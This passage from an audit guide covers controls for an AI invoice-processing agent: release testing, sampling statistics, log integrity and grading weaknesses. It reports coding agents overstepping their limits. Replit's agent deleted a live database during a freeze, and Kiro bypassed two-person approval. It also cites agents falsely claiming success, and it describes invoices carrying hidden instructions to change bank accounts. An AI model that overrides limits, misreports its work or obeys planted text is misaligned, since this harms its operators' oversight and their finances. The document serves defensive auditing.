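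Stored memory raises a different problem because the agent can write it. Suppose the agent saves a note that one supplier always bills freight separately and that the agent should accept the difference. That note is a new matching rule that nobody requested, tested or approved. The simplest solution is for the invoice agent to keep no notes between invoices, since each invoice comes with its own order and goods receipt. An agent that needs a memory could propose new rules for a person to approve.

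Changes to a supplier's settings can remove something the company relied on. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists three settings that are removed from the October 21, 2026 version of its programming interface. The settings, which include temperature, affect how randomly a model chooses its words, and requests that still include them fail. A company that had documented a low temperature as a way to make its agent more consistent would have to remove the setting and retest the agent. It would learn of the change from the errors. But if a supplier adjusted a safety filter without causing errors, the company might notice only that the agent had started handling some invoices differently.

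### Whether to treat documents as code

Documents can have the same effect as code, which is the case for treating them as code. Suppose the invoice agent consults a payables policy that requires it to query any difference above 2%. If somebody changes the figure to 20%, the agent may accept thousands of dollars in overcharges. The same change in the accounting system would require a request, a test and two other people, but changing the policy might require only access to a shared folder.

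An incident at Amazon shows how a document can mislead people through an agent. Fortune (2026) quotes Amazon's explanation that an engineer followed inaccurate advice, which an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was one of several incidents that affected Amazon's retail site. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, that its cause was unrelated to AI, and that Amazon's systems had let a user error affect more than it should have. Amazon's two accounts of the cause are hard to reconcile, because following an agent's bad advice is a user error in which AI played a part.

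Change control would not have caught the outdated wiki page, because nobody had edited it and there was no change to review. A document that agents rely on also needs an owner and a date by which the owner must confirm that it is still correct.

There are good arguments against treating documents as code. Every invoice is a document that can influence the agent, and nobody could test and approve 48,000 a year before the agent reads them. Formal approval would also discourage staff from correcting mistakes, so more pages would go out of date. Companies don't normally put a clerk's procedure manual through software change control either, although editing it changes what she does. But an agent may apply a sudden jump from 2% to 20% that a clerk might have questioned.

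The best way to decide which documents need change control is to ask whether the company wants the agent to take direction from them. The payables policy is one that does. If the agent follows ten such policies and staff edit each twice a year, the company would have 20 changes to approve a year, which is manageable. The agent could read approved copies from a folder that only the person who handles releases can change, so staff could keep editing drafts without affecting the agent. Invoices, contracts and emails should still be treated as data, and the company has to rely on limits on the agent's tools and permissions to guard against any instructions hidden in them.

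### When a supplier retires a model

On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Requests to the model now fail. Any company whose agent ran on it had 61 days to choose, test, approve and release a replacement. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

OpenAI generally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models, but may shut them down sooner for safety or compliance reasons. On June 11, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-5 on December 11. Preview versions may get only about two weeks' notice, and OpenAI advises against using them for critical work unless the customer can switch quickly.

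When a supplier retires a model, the customer chooses the replacement, and that choice is a program change. A supplier's recommendation is not evidence that the new model handles invoices the same way. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the results before switching. The customer has to do this while the old model is still available, because afterwards it can't find out how the old model would have handled a case.

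The notice may also go to the wrong person or not arrive at all. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own interface, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates that apply to them. Companies that use a model through another firm's product depend on that firm to pass on the warning. For example, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of its automation platform that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. An auditor can ask who at the company receives these notices and what that person did with the last one.

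If nobody acts in time, the invoice agent stops, and somebody will be under pressure to switch to any model that works. That switch would be an emergency change, which the company would have to test and approve afterwards. The auditor can check for such switches by comparing the release record with the supplier's usage data, which Anthropic breaks down by API key and model.

### Two coding agents on live systems

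Coding agents write and change software, and some can release it. In two incidents, agents damaged live systems because controls that companies already use for developers were missing or failed.

The first involved Replit, a company whose agent builds software from ordinary-language descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. He had declared a freeze, which should have prevented any changes. The agent told him afterward that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

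Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database and that this should never be possible. Replit started automatically separating the development and production databases, improved its recovery tools, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. According to NDTV, Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and promised to investigate what had happened.

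The missing control was the separation of development from production. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had enough access to break it. When he questioned the agent, it said it had panicked and ignored his orders. That statement is weak evidence of the cause, especially since the agent had just been wrong about whether he could recover the data. Masad's account is more useful to an auditor because it identifies a connection that should not have existed.

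The cause of the second incident, which involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro, is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack reported that an Amazon employee described this and another outage as small but "entirely foreseeable".

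Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected only a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. It also called the report of a second AWS incident entirely false.

The two accounts of the December incident are compatible, because the misconfigured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro chose to do so. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but an engineer asked to make a small fix would probably not have started by deleting the whole environment.

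The missing control was an independent approval that the system enforced before the change reached production. Kiro normally needed two people to sign off on its changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, but it was using its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected, so it could bypass that rule. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production. This is a suitable response to the failure, although The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by agents.

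Both incidents suggest the same test for the invoice company. In a copy of the live setup, the auditor can tell an agent not to make any changes, then ask for something that requires one. If the change goes through, the company is relying on the agent to obey. The auditor should also try the same change directly with the agent's account, even if the agent obeyed, because it might not next time.

### A release test for the invoice agent

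De Boer argues that agents should be tested at every release, not just once. To make this practical, the invoice company could give each approved setup (model version, instructions, tool definitions, permissions and policy documents) a single release number. If the log records that number for every invoice, an auditor can trace any posting to the setup that produced it and to the person who approved that setup. The company can also restore an earlier setup as a whole, if the supplier still offers the model.

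The test could use 60 invented invoices with known correct outcomes. Because the agent does not always act the same way, the company would run each one ten times, for 600 runs in total.

| Type of case | Cases | Runs | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 300 | The invoice matches its order and goods receipt | At least 291 correct, with no case wrong more than twice |
| Exception | 15 | 150 | The supplier bills for 12 machines but delivered 10 | At least 147 correct, with no case wrong more than once |
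| Hostile | 15 | 150 | Small print tells the reader to change the bank account | No attempt to follow the hidden instruction |

An agent that gets 2% of invoices wrong, the rate assumed earlier, would average six errors in the 300 ordinary runs. The pass mark allows nine because the number will vary by chance. Each case also has its own limit because a good average can hide one type of invoice that the agent nearly always gets wrong.

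In the hostile cases, an attempt by the agent should count as a failure even if the accounting system's permissions block it, because the attempt shows that strangers can still direct the agent. The company should not relax those permissions even after 150 clean runs.

The test should run in a copy of the accounting system that has no connection to the bank, and the agent being tested should otherwise have the same tools and permissions as the live agent. A fixed program can compare the entries in the copy, rather than the agent's summary, with the expected result.

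Someone other than the developer should keep the test cases. The developer should not see the hostile ones, or he may tune the instructions to pass them without making the agent safer in general. The head of accounts payable would approve a release that passes, and the systems administrator would install it. If a release fails, lowering the pass mark should require the financial controller's approval and a written reason. Otherwise the company could remove the requirement it had failed to meet, as GSA did with its bot policy.

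The company should also keep its own copy of the test cases and past results. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for both its developer testing tools and its service for storing reusable instructions, and told customers to move the instructions into their own code. A company that kept its agent's instructions and tests only with OpenAI would have to move the instructions and the tests for checking that move at the same time.

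The last part of the test is a list of the changes that require a rerun:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New or replacement model | All 600 runs, on both the old model and the new one |
| Instructions, tool definitions or rules in stored memory | All 600 runs |
| A new permission or data source | All 600 runs, as well as the access review that the change triggers |
| Removal of a permission | The ordinary and exception cases, to check that the agent can still do its job |
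| A policy the agent follows | All 600 runs, after updating any expected results that the policy changes |
| A known change to the supplier's settings | All 600 runs |
| A supplier's phone number, or a new invoice | Nothing |
| No known change for a month | All 600 runs, in case something changed without notice |

Six hundred runs equal about four and a half days of the agent's normal work, but the copy can do them much faster because it doesn't have to wait for invoices to arrive. Rerunning the test is therefore practical even for a small edit to the instructions. If the monthly rerun gives clearly worse results with the same release number, the company should suspend automatic payments while it looks for a change at the supplier or in something the release number doesn't cover.

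## Testing whether the controls worked

A company can give its agent narrow permissions, a second approver and a careful release test, but any of these controls might have failed during the year. Most of the evidence of how they operated is in logs, so the auditor has to check the logs first.

### Whether the log is complete and unaltered

Under GAO's *FISCAM*, auditors should assess information from the audited body before using it to test controls. If they plan to sample from a list, they should confirm that it is complete, accurate and valid, for instance by checking the settings used to export it. At the invoice company, an export limited to completed runs would leave out the ones that crashed halfway, which may be the most interesting.

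The agent's run log is only one of several records, and different parties control them:

| Record | What it can show | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's run log | The text the agent read, and each tool call with its result | Whoever administers the agent's software |
| Accounting system log | Which account posted or changed what, and when | Administrators of the accounting system |
| Model supplier's usage record | How often the agent called the model | The supplier |
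| Bank statement | Which payments left, and to which accounts | The bank |

To test completeness, the auditor compares these records. Suppose the accounting system shows 48,000 postings by the agent's account in the year, but the run log shows only 47,940 runs that ended in a posting. Either 60 runs are missing from the log, or someone else used the account's password. The auditor should also start from the run log and look for postings that never reached the accounting system. If the software numbers its entries, a gap in the numbers is another sign that some are missing.

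A log that is complete on the day of the audit may still have been edited earlier. The simplest protection is to copy each entry immediately to storage where neither the agent nor its administrators can change or delete anything. The company can also chain the entries together. Software calculates a fingerprint for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, and sends the latest fingerprint to the financial controller every day. If somebody later altered an entry, the recalculated fingerprints would no longer match the controller's copies. But the chain can't reveal an action that the software never logged, or show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

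KPMG suggests asking to what extent logs of an agent's key actions are available and how the company retains them. For the invoice agent, the log entry for each run should include the email and attachments, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the release number of the agent's setup. The company has to start keeping these records before the audit period begins, because an auditor can't reconstruct them afterwards. The company should also check that the software is saving them, a check HUD failed to make with its bots.

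Some evidence, such as emailed invoices and downloaded bank statements, comes from outside the company. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) describes amendments that specify how auditors should evaluate the reliability of such electronic information when the company gives it to them. The PCAOB adopted the amendments for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025.

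### What an agent's explanation is worth

Auditors ask people why they did things and check the answers against other evidence. According to GAO, an answer is more reliable if the person is competent, knowledgeable, independent and honest. Written answers are generally more reliable than spoken ones, and answers from several people are usually more reliable than one person's.

These rules of thumb don't work for an agent. Its answers are always in writing, so the written form doesn't make them more reliable, and ten runs of the same model are not ten independent sources. If the auditor asks in December why the agent changed a bank account in March, a new run of the model produces the answer. That run has no information about the March run beyond what the log or the question supplies, so it can give a plausible reason that isn't the real one. A reason that the agent wrote in March is better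 evidence of what it produced at the time, but not of what caused the change.

Agents are often wrong even about whether they finished a task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final messages with regraded results on 97 professional tasks. Confirmed false claims of success ranged from 17 tasks for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's were overclaims without a concrete defect behind them, and the researchers stress that a false report does not show that the agent knew it was false. They didn't test explanations of causes, but if an agent misreports its results, its account of its reasons is hardly dependable either.

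Having another model assess the explanations may not help much. Sediqin and colleagues cite earlier work that tested whether models could detect false claims of success. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and confident language tended to mislead them.

An experiment gives better evidence of a cause. The auditor can run the March email through a test copy of the agent ten times, then ten more times without the line of small print. If the agent changes the bank account in seven of the first ten runs and none of the second ten, the line very probably caused the change. The test works only if the company kept the email and the old setup, and the supplier still offers the model.

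The agent's explanation is still useful as a lead. If the agent wrote that it accepted an invoice because the warehouse had received 12 machines, the auditor knows to check that the goods receipt shows 12.

### Why one test can be enough for a program

A clerk who compares every invoice with its order on Monday may skip a few on Friday, when she is tired or busy, so the auditor has to sample her work across the year. GAO calls for statistical sampling of controls that operate daily or more often. For controls that people perform less often, it suggests testing two of four quarterly instances, two to four of 12 monthly ones, or five to nine of 52 weekly ones. But for an application control, the auditor may observe only one or a few instances, provided that the general controls behind it work.

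Toshkoff and Sacramone describe the consulting firm Protiviti's approach to such a test in *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*. Suppose the invoice company's accounting system accepts differences of up to 2% between an invoice and its order. The auditor confirms that the setting is 2%, then submits one invoice that is 1% too high, which the system should accept, and another that is 3% too high, which it should reject. These two cases make up the "test of one" for this type of transaction.

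Benchmarking lets the auditor rely on this result in later years, as long as the program is unchanged and its general controls still work. The PCAOB's AS 2201 allows this because fully automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". The auditor also has to consider the files and settings that the control uses. AS 2201 sets no fixed date for a new test, but Toshkoff and Sacramone say three years is customary.

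The method also assumes that the same program gives the same result for the same input, which is so obvious for ordinary software that AS 2201 doesn't state it. An agent can give different results for the same input even if nobody has changed it, so one correct result doesn't establish what it will do with an identical invoice tomorrow. This is true even though the reason AS 2201 does give, read literally, might seem to cover an agent, which doesn't get tired or rush to finish.

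An agent is also poorly suited to benchmarking under the factors the PCAOB lists. Benchmarking works best when the auditor can match the control to a defined program, the application rarely changes, and a reliable report gives the date of the version in use. The auditor can't match the invoice agent's decision to accept a small difference to specific lines of code, because the decision depends on another company's model, the agent's instructions and the text of the invoice.

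### How consistently agents repeat a task

Researchers score repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all of them to succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 73% chance of succeeding all three times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks and criticizes the common practice of reporting success from a single run. Pass^k is more useful to an auditor because it shows whether a good result is likely to recur.

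In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. If *p* is the share of successful runs on a task, their consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Giving constant failure a high score suits an auditor, since a single test would reveal the problem.

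Consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, to turn off deliberate randomness. Small differences in how the supplier's computers carry out the calculations can still change the result, so a company can't make an agent repeatable just by adjusting a setting. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer service tasks, but there were only 26 of these tasks, and a model judged the violations.

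Newer models are also inconsistent. Sediqin and colleagues ran 50 of their tasks five times on each of five agents and graded each result as pass, partial or fail. GPT-5.6 Sol's result changed category on 18% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6's on 46%. On a separate set of command-line tasks, 68 of 180 recorded passes were not repeated consistently across five runs. Claude Fable 5.1 accounted for 21 of those.

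Their results also suggest how much a test of one would prove. In a larger trial with 87 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once but only 12 all five times. Those 12 tasks accounted for 60 of its roughly 84 successful runs. An auditor who saw one successful run would therefore have had about a 29% chance of seeing a task that the agent failed in at least one other run. The measurements themselves vary, and in the larger trial Sonnet's result changed category on only 25% of tasks.

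Consistency also depends on the type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at multi-stage analytical tasks. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on the tasks labeled "stop", where it passed all three attempts at every task it passed at least once (its pass^3 equaled its pass@3). On the tasks labeled "divert", 11 of 13 agents had no task where they got every decision right on all three attempts.

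Other results look more reassuring. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on planning problems and found that its overall pass rate varied only modestly. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) reports success rates of 99.3% for GPT-4o mini and 98.8% for GPT-4o, both older models, in a test of invoice reconciliation with 1,980 instances. This test is the closest to the invoice agent's work, and it suggests that agents do much better on uniform, narrow tasks. A 99.3% success rate would still mean 28 failures a month among 4,000 invoices.

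A steady average doesn't justify a test of one either. Sediqin and colleagues found that the average score barely moved between runs because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. The invoice agent could make 80 errors every month, but on different invoices each time.

The company may be able to reduce the variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan as possible causes. If the invoice agent's instructions say to accept "small" differences, replacing "small" with "up to 2%" removes one reason for the agent to decide differently between runs.

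### How many items an auditor has to test

An agent's results vary, so an auditor has to sample its work, as they would a clerk's. The auditor first defines what counts as a deviation in terms clear enough to test, such as "posted an invoice without a matching goods receipt" rather than "used poor judgment."

Suppose a share *p* of the agent's invoices contain a deviation. The chance that one randomly chosen invoice is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, the auditor wants a clean sample to be no more than 5% likely if the true rate is *p*:

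(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size, which the auditor rounds up:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a 5% deviation rate, this is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. Solving the same equation for *p* gives the lowest deviation rate that a clean sample of a given size rules out. For 25 items, *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/25</sup>, or about 11%.

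| Clean items | Rules out rates above | Deviations a month at that rate | Work at five minutes an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 450 | 2 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 200 | 5 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 40 | 25 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 4 | 250 hours |

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. The largest sample in the table is about 6% of the year's 48,000 invoices, so the error is slight.

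All these figures require a sample with no deviations. If the invoice agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, a sample of 59 has only about a 30% chance of containing no deviations, even though the true rate is well below 5%. The auditor would need 93 items to allow for one deviation and still rule out rates above 5%. This is why GAO tells auditors to consider the rate they expect as well as the rate they can tolerate. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective even if it sometimes fails.

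GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) applies the same logic to dollar amounts. Even if a sample contains no misstatements, the auditor has to allow for misstatements in the items that weren't sampled.

The tolerable deviation rate depends on how much harm each deviation can do. At a rate of 0.1%, the agent would have four deviations a month, or 48 a year. Misspelled supplier references wouldn't matter at that rate, but if each deviation sent $9,900 to a thief, the company would lose $475,200 a year. Even establishing that the rate was no higher than 0.1% would have taken 250 hours of testing.

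### Why a large clean sample can mislead

The calculation assumes that invoices come from a stable mix, but an attacker chooses what to send, can keep trying until something works, and can then use it again. Suppose five of the year's 48,000 invoices contained hidden instructions. A random sample of 2,995 would have about a 72% chance of including none of them. The auditor could then report a deviation rate below 0.1% without having seen the agent handle any attack.

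The agent may also change during the year. If the company replaced the model on October 1, a random sample of 59 invoices from the whole year would include only about 15 from the new version, and 15 clean items rule out only rates above 18%. The auditor should group the invoices by release number and draw a separate sample for each release. With 12 releases in a year and a tolerable rate of 5%, the auditor would need 12 samples of 59, or 708 invoices.

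An opinion on internal control under AS 2201 concerns a point in time, so the auditor can skip testing the agent's old version if the new one has run long enough to test. But if the audit of the financial statements relies on the agent's checks for the whole year, the auditor needs evidence for both versions.

Clusters of errors can also mislead. A random sample from the whole year gives a fair estimate of the average error rate even if all the errors come from one supplier, but it may miss that supplier altogether. If a supplier with 40 invoices a year changed its layout and the agent got every one wrong, a sample of 299 would have about a 78% chance of containing none of them. Drawing the whole sample from one convenient month would be worse, because the errors might all have happened in another. Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. KPMG warns that agents may rely on another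 agent's flawed output because checking it is not part of their task.

Clusters matter most when the auditor counts repeated runs of the same test case. Sediqin and colleagues found that 78% of the variation in Sonnet 4.6's scores came from differences between tasks and only 22% from differences between runs. Repeating a case therefore adds less information than testing a new one. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

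effective sample = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs per case and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between cases. The invoice agent's release test includes 150 hostile runs, with ten runs on each of 15 cases. If *ρ* were also 0.78 for these cases, the 150 runs would be worth only about 19 independent ones. A clean result would then rule out rates above roughly 15% rather than 2%, so the company would learn more from 150 different cases run once each. Repeated runs are still useful for finding cases that the agent handles inconsistently.

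### Alternatives to sampling

The auditor could avoid the weakness of sampling by testing every transaction. GAO notes that automated tools make this possible, and the SEC notice reports that auditors sometimes analyze entire populations of transactions. At the invoice company, a program could compare all 48,000 postings with their orders, goods receipts and bank accounts. This would remove the uncertainty from sampling, and it would find the supplier whose 40 invoices all went wrong if the errors broke one of the program's rules. Somebody would have to investigate the invoices the program flagged. If it flagged 2%, or 960 a year, this would take 80 hours at five minutes each.

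The comparison is only as reliable as its rules and records. To catch an amount the agent misread, the program has to check the original invoice, not the agent's entry. A year in which the comparison finds no problems also doesn't show how the agent would respond to an attack that nobody attempted. Under AS 2201, the auditor cannot infer that a control works just because other audit procedures found no misstatements.

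Planted test cases cover events too rare to appear in a sample. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) offers a useful example, with 60 supplier invoices whose correct treatment the scorers know. The system must flag the invoices that a person should review, but its builder never sees examples of several of the fault types. The scoring separates the share of bad invoices caught from overall accuracy. The system also earns points for naming the right fault and giving enough detail for a clerk to act on.

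An auditor could set up an invented supplier with a blocked bank account and send invoices containing hidden instructions to the live mailbox at unannounced times. Under AS 2201, auditors should already vary their tests to make them less predictable. The financial controller would have to know about the test and reverse any resulting entries. If the agent ignored the hidden instructions in 59 varied cases, the auditor would have some evidence about similar attacks, but couldn't establish a general rate of resistance because a thief might invent a different kind of attack.

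The most convincing answer is to put the limit in fixed software, where a test of one still works. If the payment system rejects any payment to a bank account that differs from the one in the supplier's record, and the agent can't edit that record, the company doesn't have to know how often the agent tries to pay a thief. The auditor can submit one payment to the right account and one to a wrong account, and check that nobody has changed the rule. This fits Jing's experiment, in which enforcement outside the model worked far better than instructions.

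A fixed rule prevents only the errors it checks for. If a supplier bills $1,090 for part of a $5,000 order and the agent enters $1,900, the accounting system may accept the invoice because enough of the order is still open. The rule limits how much the company can overpay on the order, but the auditor still has to test how accurately the agent reads invoices.

### Sorting the invoice agent's controls

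For each control, the auditor asks who or what makes the decision. The auditor can test a fixed program once for each type of transaction, but needs to test a sample of decisions if a person or the agent makes them.

The table assumes that the company has made the changes recommended earlier, including removing the agent's permission to edit supplier records.

| Control | What decides | How to test it |
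|---|---|---|
| The agent's account cannot edit supplier records | Accounting system | Once, by trying an edit directly with the account |
| Payments go only to the bank account on file | Payment system | Once, with a right account and a wrong one |
| An invoice needs an open order and a goods receipt | Accounting system | Once for each type, such as full deliveries, part deliveries and credit notes |
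| Payments above $10,000 wait for the treasurer | Payment system | Once, with amounts just below and just above the limit |
| The day's payments cannot exceed a set total | Payment system | Once, with a payment that would pass the limit |
| The treasurer checks each large payment | A person | A sample of 59 from about 2,400 a year |
| A clerk confirms new bank details with the supplier | A person | A sample, or every change if there are only a few |
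| The manager reviews the agent's access each quarter | A person | Two of the four reviews |
| The agent reads the invoice correctly | The agent | A separate sample for each release, checked against the original invoices |
| The agent judges whether a difference needs a query | The agent | A separate sample for each release, plus planted exceptions |
| The agent ignores instructions hidden in invoices | The agent | Varied planted cases, but the company should not rely on this control |

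The five fixed controls need perhaps 15 test transactions in total. If the tests succeed, the auditor can rely on the results in later years as long as the programs, their settings and the general controls around them remain sound. The two samples of the agent's ordinary work would need 59 items each, and the auditor would have to repeat both samples for each new model release. One set of 59 invoices could serve as both samples if enough of them contained differences for the agent to judge, but most invoices probably match.

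To test the treasurer's check, the auditor should pick payments she approved, repeat her comparison with the original documents, and find out what she did about any she should not have approved.

Under AS 2201, a financial auditor tests the controls that matter to the conclusion and can leave out redundant ones, so not every row in the table needs testing. If the fixed limits and an independent check of the invoice amounts would prevent or catch a material error, the auditor need not rely on the agent's judgment as a control. The company may still want to test that judgment, since 80 errors a month cost money even if they never add up to a material misstatement.

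## Rating weaknesses and relying on a vendor's audit

After testing the controls, the auditor has to decide how serious each failure is. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, a control is deficient if its design or operation does not allow management or employees, in their normal work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. The standard distinguishes three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | What the auditor does |
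|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control is missing, badly designed or not working | Tells management in writing |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting to know about | Also tells the board's audit committee in writing |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement | Tells both in writing and gives an adverse opinion on internal control |

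A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to investors. A "reasonable possibility" is anything more than a remote chance, and the auditor doesn't have to estimate a percentage. One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion on internal control, even if the financial statements are correct.

### What could happen, and how large it could be

The grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large it could be, whether or not one has occurred. GSA's argument that its bots had caused no security incidents would therefore not lower a grade.

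The auditor judges the size of a possible misstatement by the value and volume of the transactions that the weakness affects. Suppose a misstatement of $2 million would be material for the invoice company. The 3,800 invoices a month that it pays automatically average $2,500 each, or $9.5 million in total. The 200 larger ones average $30,000 each, or $6 million in total, so the agent handles $15.5 million a month. The auditor wouldn't assume that all of it could go wrong, because small misstatements are often more likely than large ones.

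Several lesser deficiencies that affect the same account can together amount to a material weakness. AS 2201 also has auditors consider whether prudent officials who knew about the deficiency would still feel reasonably assured that the company records its transactions properly.

The opinion applies to a single date, normally year-end, so a company that finds a serious weakness in September can still avoid an adverse opinion if it fixes the control early enough for the auditor to test the new version.

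### General controls and compensating controls

A weak IT general control rarely causes a misstatement by itself. If five administrators share a password, no figure in the ledger changes until someone uses it to alter a record or switch off a check. AS 2201 has no separate scale for rating weaknesses in general controls, but it directs auditors to consider how far one control relies on others and how deficiencies interact. The auditor therefore lists the application controls that depend on the weak general control and asks what misstatements could get through if each of them failed.

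A compensating control can lower a weakness's rating if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. A manager who compares monthly spending with the budget but investigates only differences above $3 million, for example, could miss a $2 million misstatement. The company also has to operate the control itself. An auditor's check of every change of bank details doesn't count, even if it finds nothing wrong, because the auditor's procedures are not part of the company's internal control.

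### Finding 1: the agent can edit bank details and propose payments

If the agent still has these two conflicting duties at year-end, a false email could lead it to pay a thief. The ledger would then show the invoice as paid, although the company would probably still owe the supplier. The accounts would understate the company's liabilities and omit the loss.

Large payments are also at risk, because the treasurer's screen doesn't show that a bank account has changed. If the ten largest suppliers receive $3 million a month between them, diverting their payments for one month would cause a material misstatement.

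The company has three controls that might compensate:

- **Bank reconciliation.** This wouldn't help. The stolen payment has the same amount and date as the ledger entry, so the two match.
- **Comparison with suppliers' statements.** Each month an accountant compares the ledger with statements from suppliers that account for 80% of spending. She would notice that a large supplier still considered its invoice unpaid. The remaining suppliers receive $3.1 million a month, and a thief would have to divert about two-thirds of that to reach $2 million in a month.
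- **Confirmation of new accounts.** The accounting system blocks every new bank account until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number that the agent cannot edit.

If the company has only the bank reconciliation, this finding is a material weakness. The comparison with statements would probably reduce it to a significant deficiency if the accountant did it reliably and before the company published its results. The company could still lose money, but it would find the loss in time to record it. Confirming new accounts would prevent most thefts and could reduce the finding to a deficiency.

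Without the last two controls, auditors could disagree about whether ten diversions in a month are reasonably possible. One might argue that unpaid suppliers would complain before the company published its results. Another might reply that the company doesn't control when suppliers complain, and that an agent that acts on one false email may well act on ten. The case for a material weakness is stronger, because cash is easy to steal and the thief can try as often as he likes.

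### Finding 2: the agent's owner left and nobody replaced her

The head of accounts payable, who was the agent's owner, left in February. Her successor runs the department, but nobody made him the agent's owner. The lack of an owner doesn't directly cause a misstatement, so the auditor asks which controls the former head performed. She took part in the quarterly access reviews, approved new releases and received the model supplier's notices.

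If the financial controller did this work as backup owner, the finding is a deficiency, since the list of agents is out of date but the controls still worked. If nobody did it and the company missed three access reviews, the agent could have gained a dangerous permission without anyone noticing. An automatic alert to the controller whenever the agent's permissions change would compensate for much of this risk, provided she acts on it.

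Without the alert, a rating of significant deficiency seems right. The agent handles $186 million of invoices a year, and the audit committee would want to know that nobody was responsible for the agent.

Suppose the auditor also finds that the agent's permissions didn't change all year and that the fixed payment limits worked. Some auditors might lower the grade to a deficiency, because the controls that depend on the reviews were sound. Others might keep the grade, because AS 2201 also lists a deficiency's possible future consequences as a factor, and nobody would notice if an administrator added a permission next month.

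This finding and the first could also together amount to a material weakness, even if each alone is only a significant deficiency. Both affect payments to suppliers, and the missing owner would have been the person most likely to question the editing permission.

### Finding 3: the company changed the model without a test

On October 1, an administrator switched the agent to a new model without running the release test. By year-end, the agent had used the new model to handle 12,000 invoices worth $46.5 million.

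GAO describes a finding in terms of its criteria, condition, cause and effect:

- **Criteria:** the company's policy requires 600 test runs before a new model goes live.
- **Condition:** there were none.
- **Cause:** the supplier retired the old model, and its warning went to the head of accounts payable, who had left.
- **Effect:** nobody knew how accurately the new model read the company's invoices.

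The cause shows that running the test late won't be enough to prevent a repeat. The company also needs to give the agent a new owner.

Errors would have to reach about 4.3% of the invoices' total value, all in the same direction, to misstate the accounts by $2 million. Suppose a separate fixed program reads the total on each invoice and flags any posting that differs by more than $500. The errors it doesn't flag could reach $2 million only if at least 4,000 of the 12,000 postings were wrong. If the auditor tests that program and it works, the finding is only a deficiency. Without the program, the finding is probably a significant deficiency, or a material weakness if the company had no other check on the amounts.

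Auditors could disagree about how to treat a release test that the company runs and passes in January. The result is reasonable evidence that the new model's errors were limited, so it may affect the estimate of how large a misstatement could be. But the test isn't a compensating control, because it didn't operate before year-end.

### What SOC reports cover

Many companies rent an agent from a supplier or run their own on a supplier's model. Under AS 2201, if a supplier's services are part of the company's internal control over financial reporting, the auditor must also consider the supplier's activities. A customer's auditor can seldom test a large supplier directly, so auditors often use a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. According to the Journal of Accountancy (2026), independent accountants produce these reports by examining the controls of suppliers such as cloud providers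 and payroll processors. The accountants follow standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

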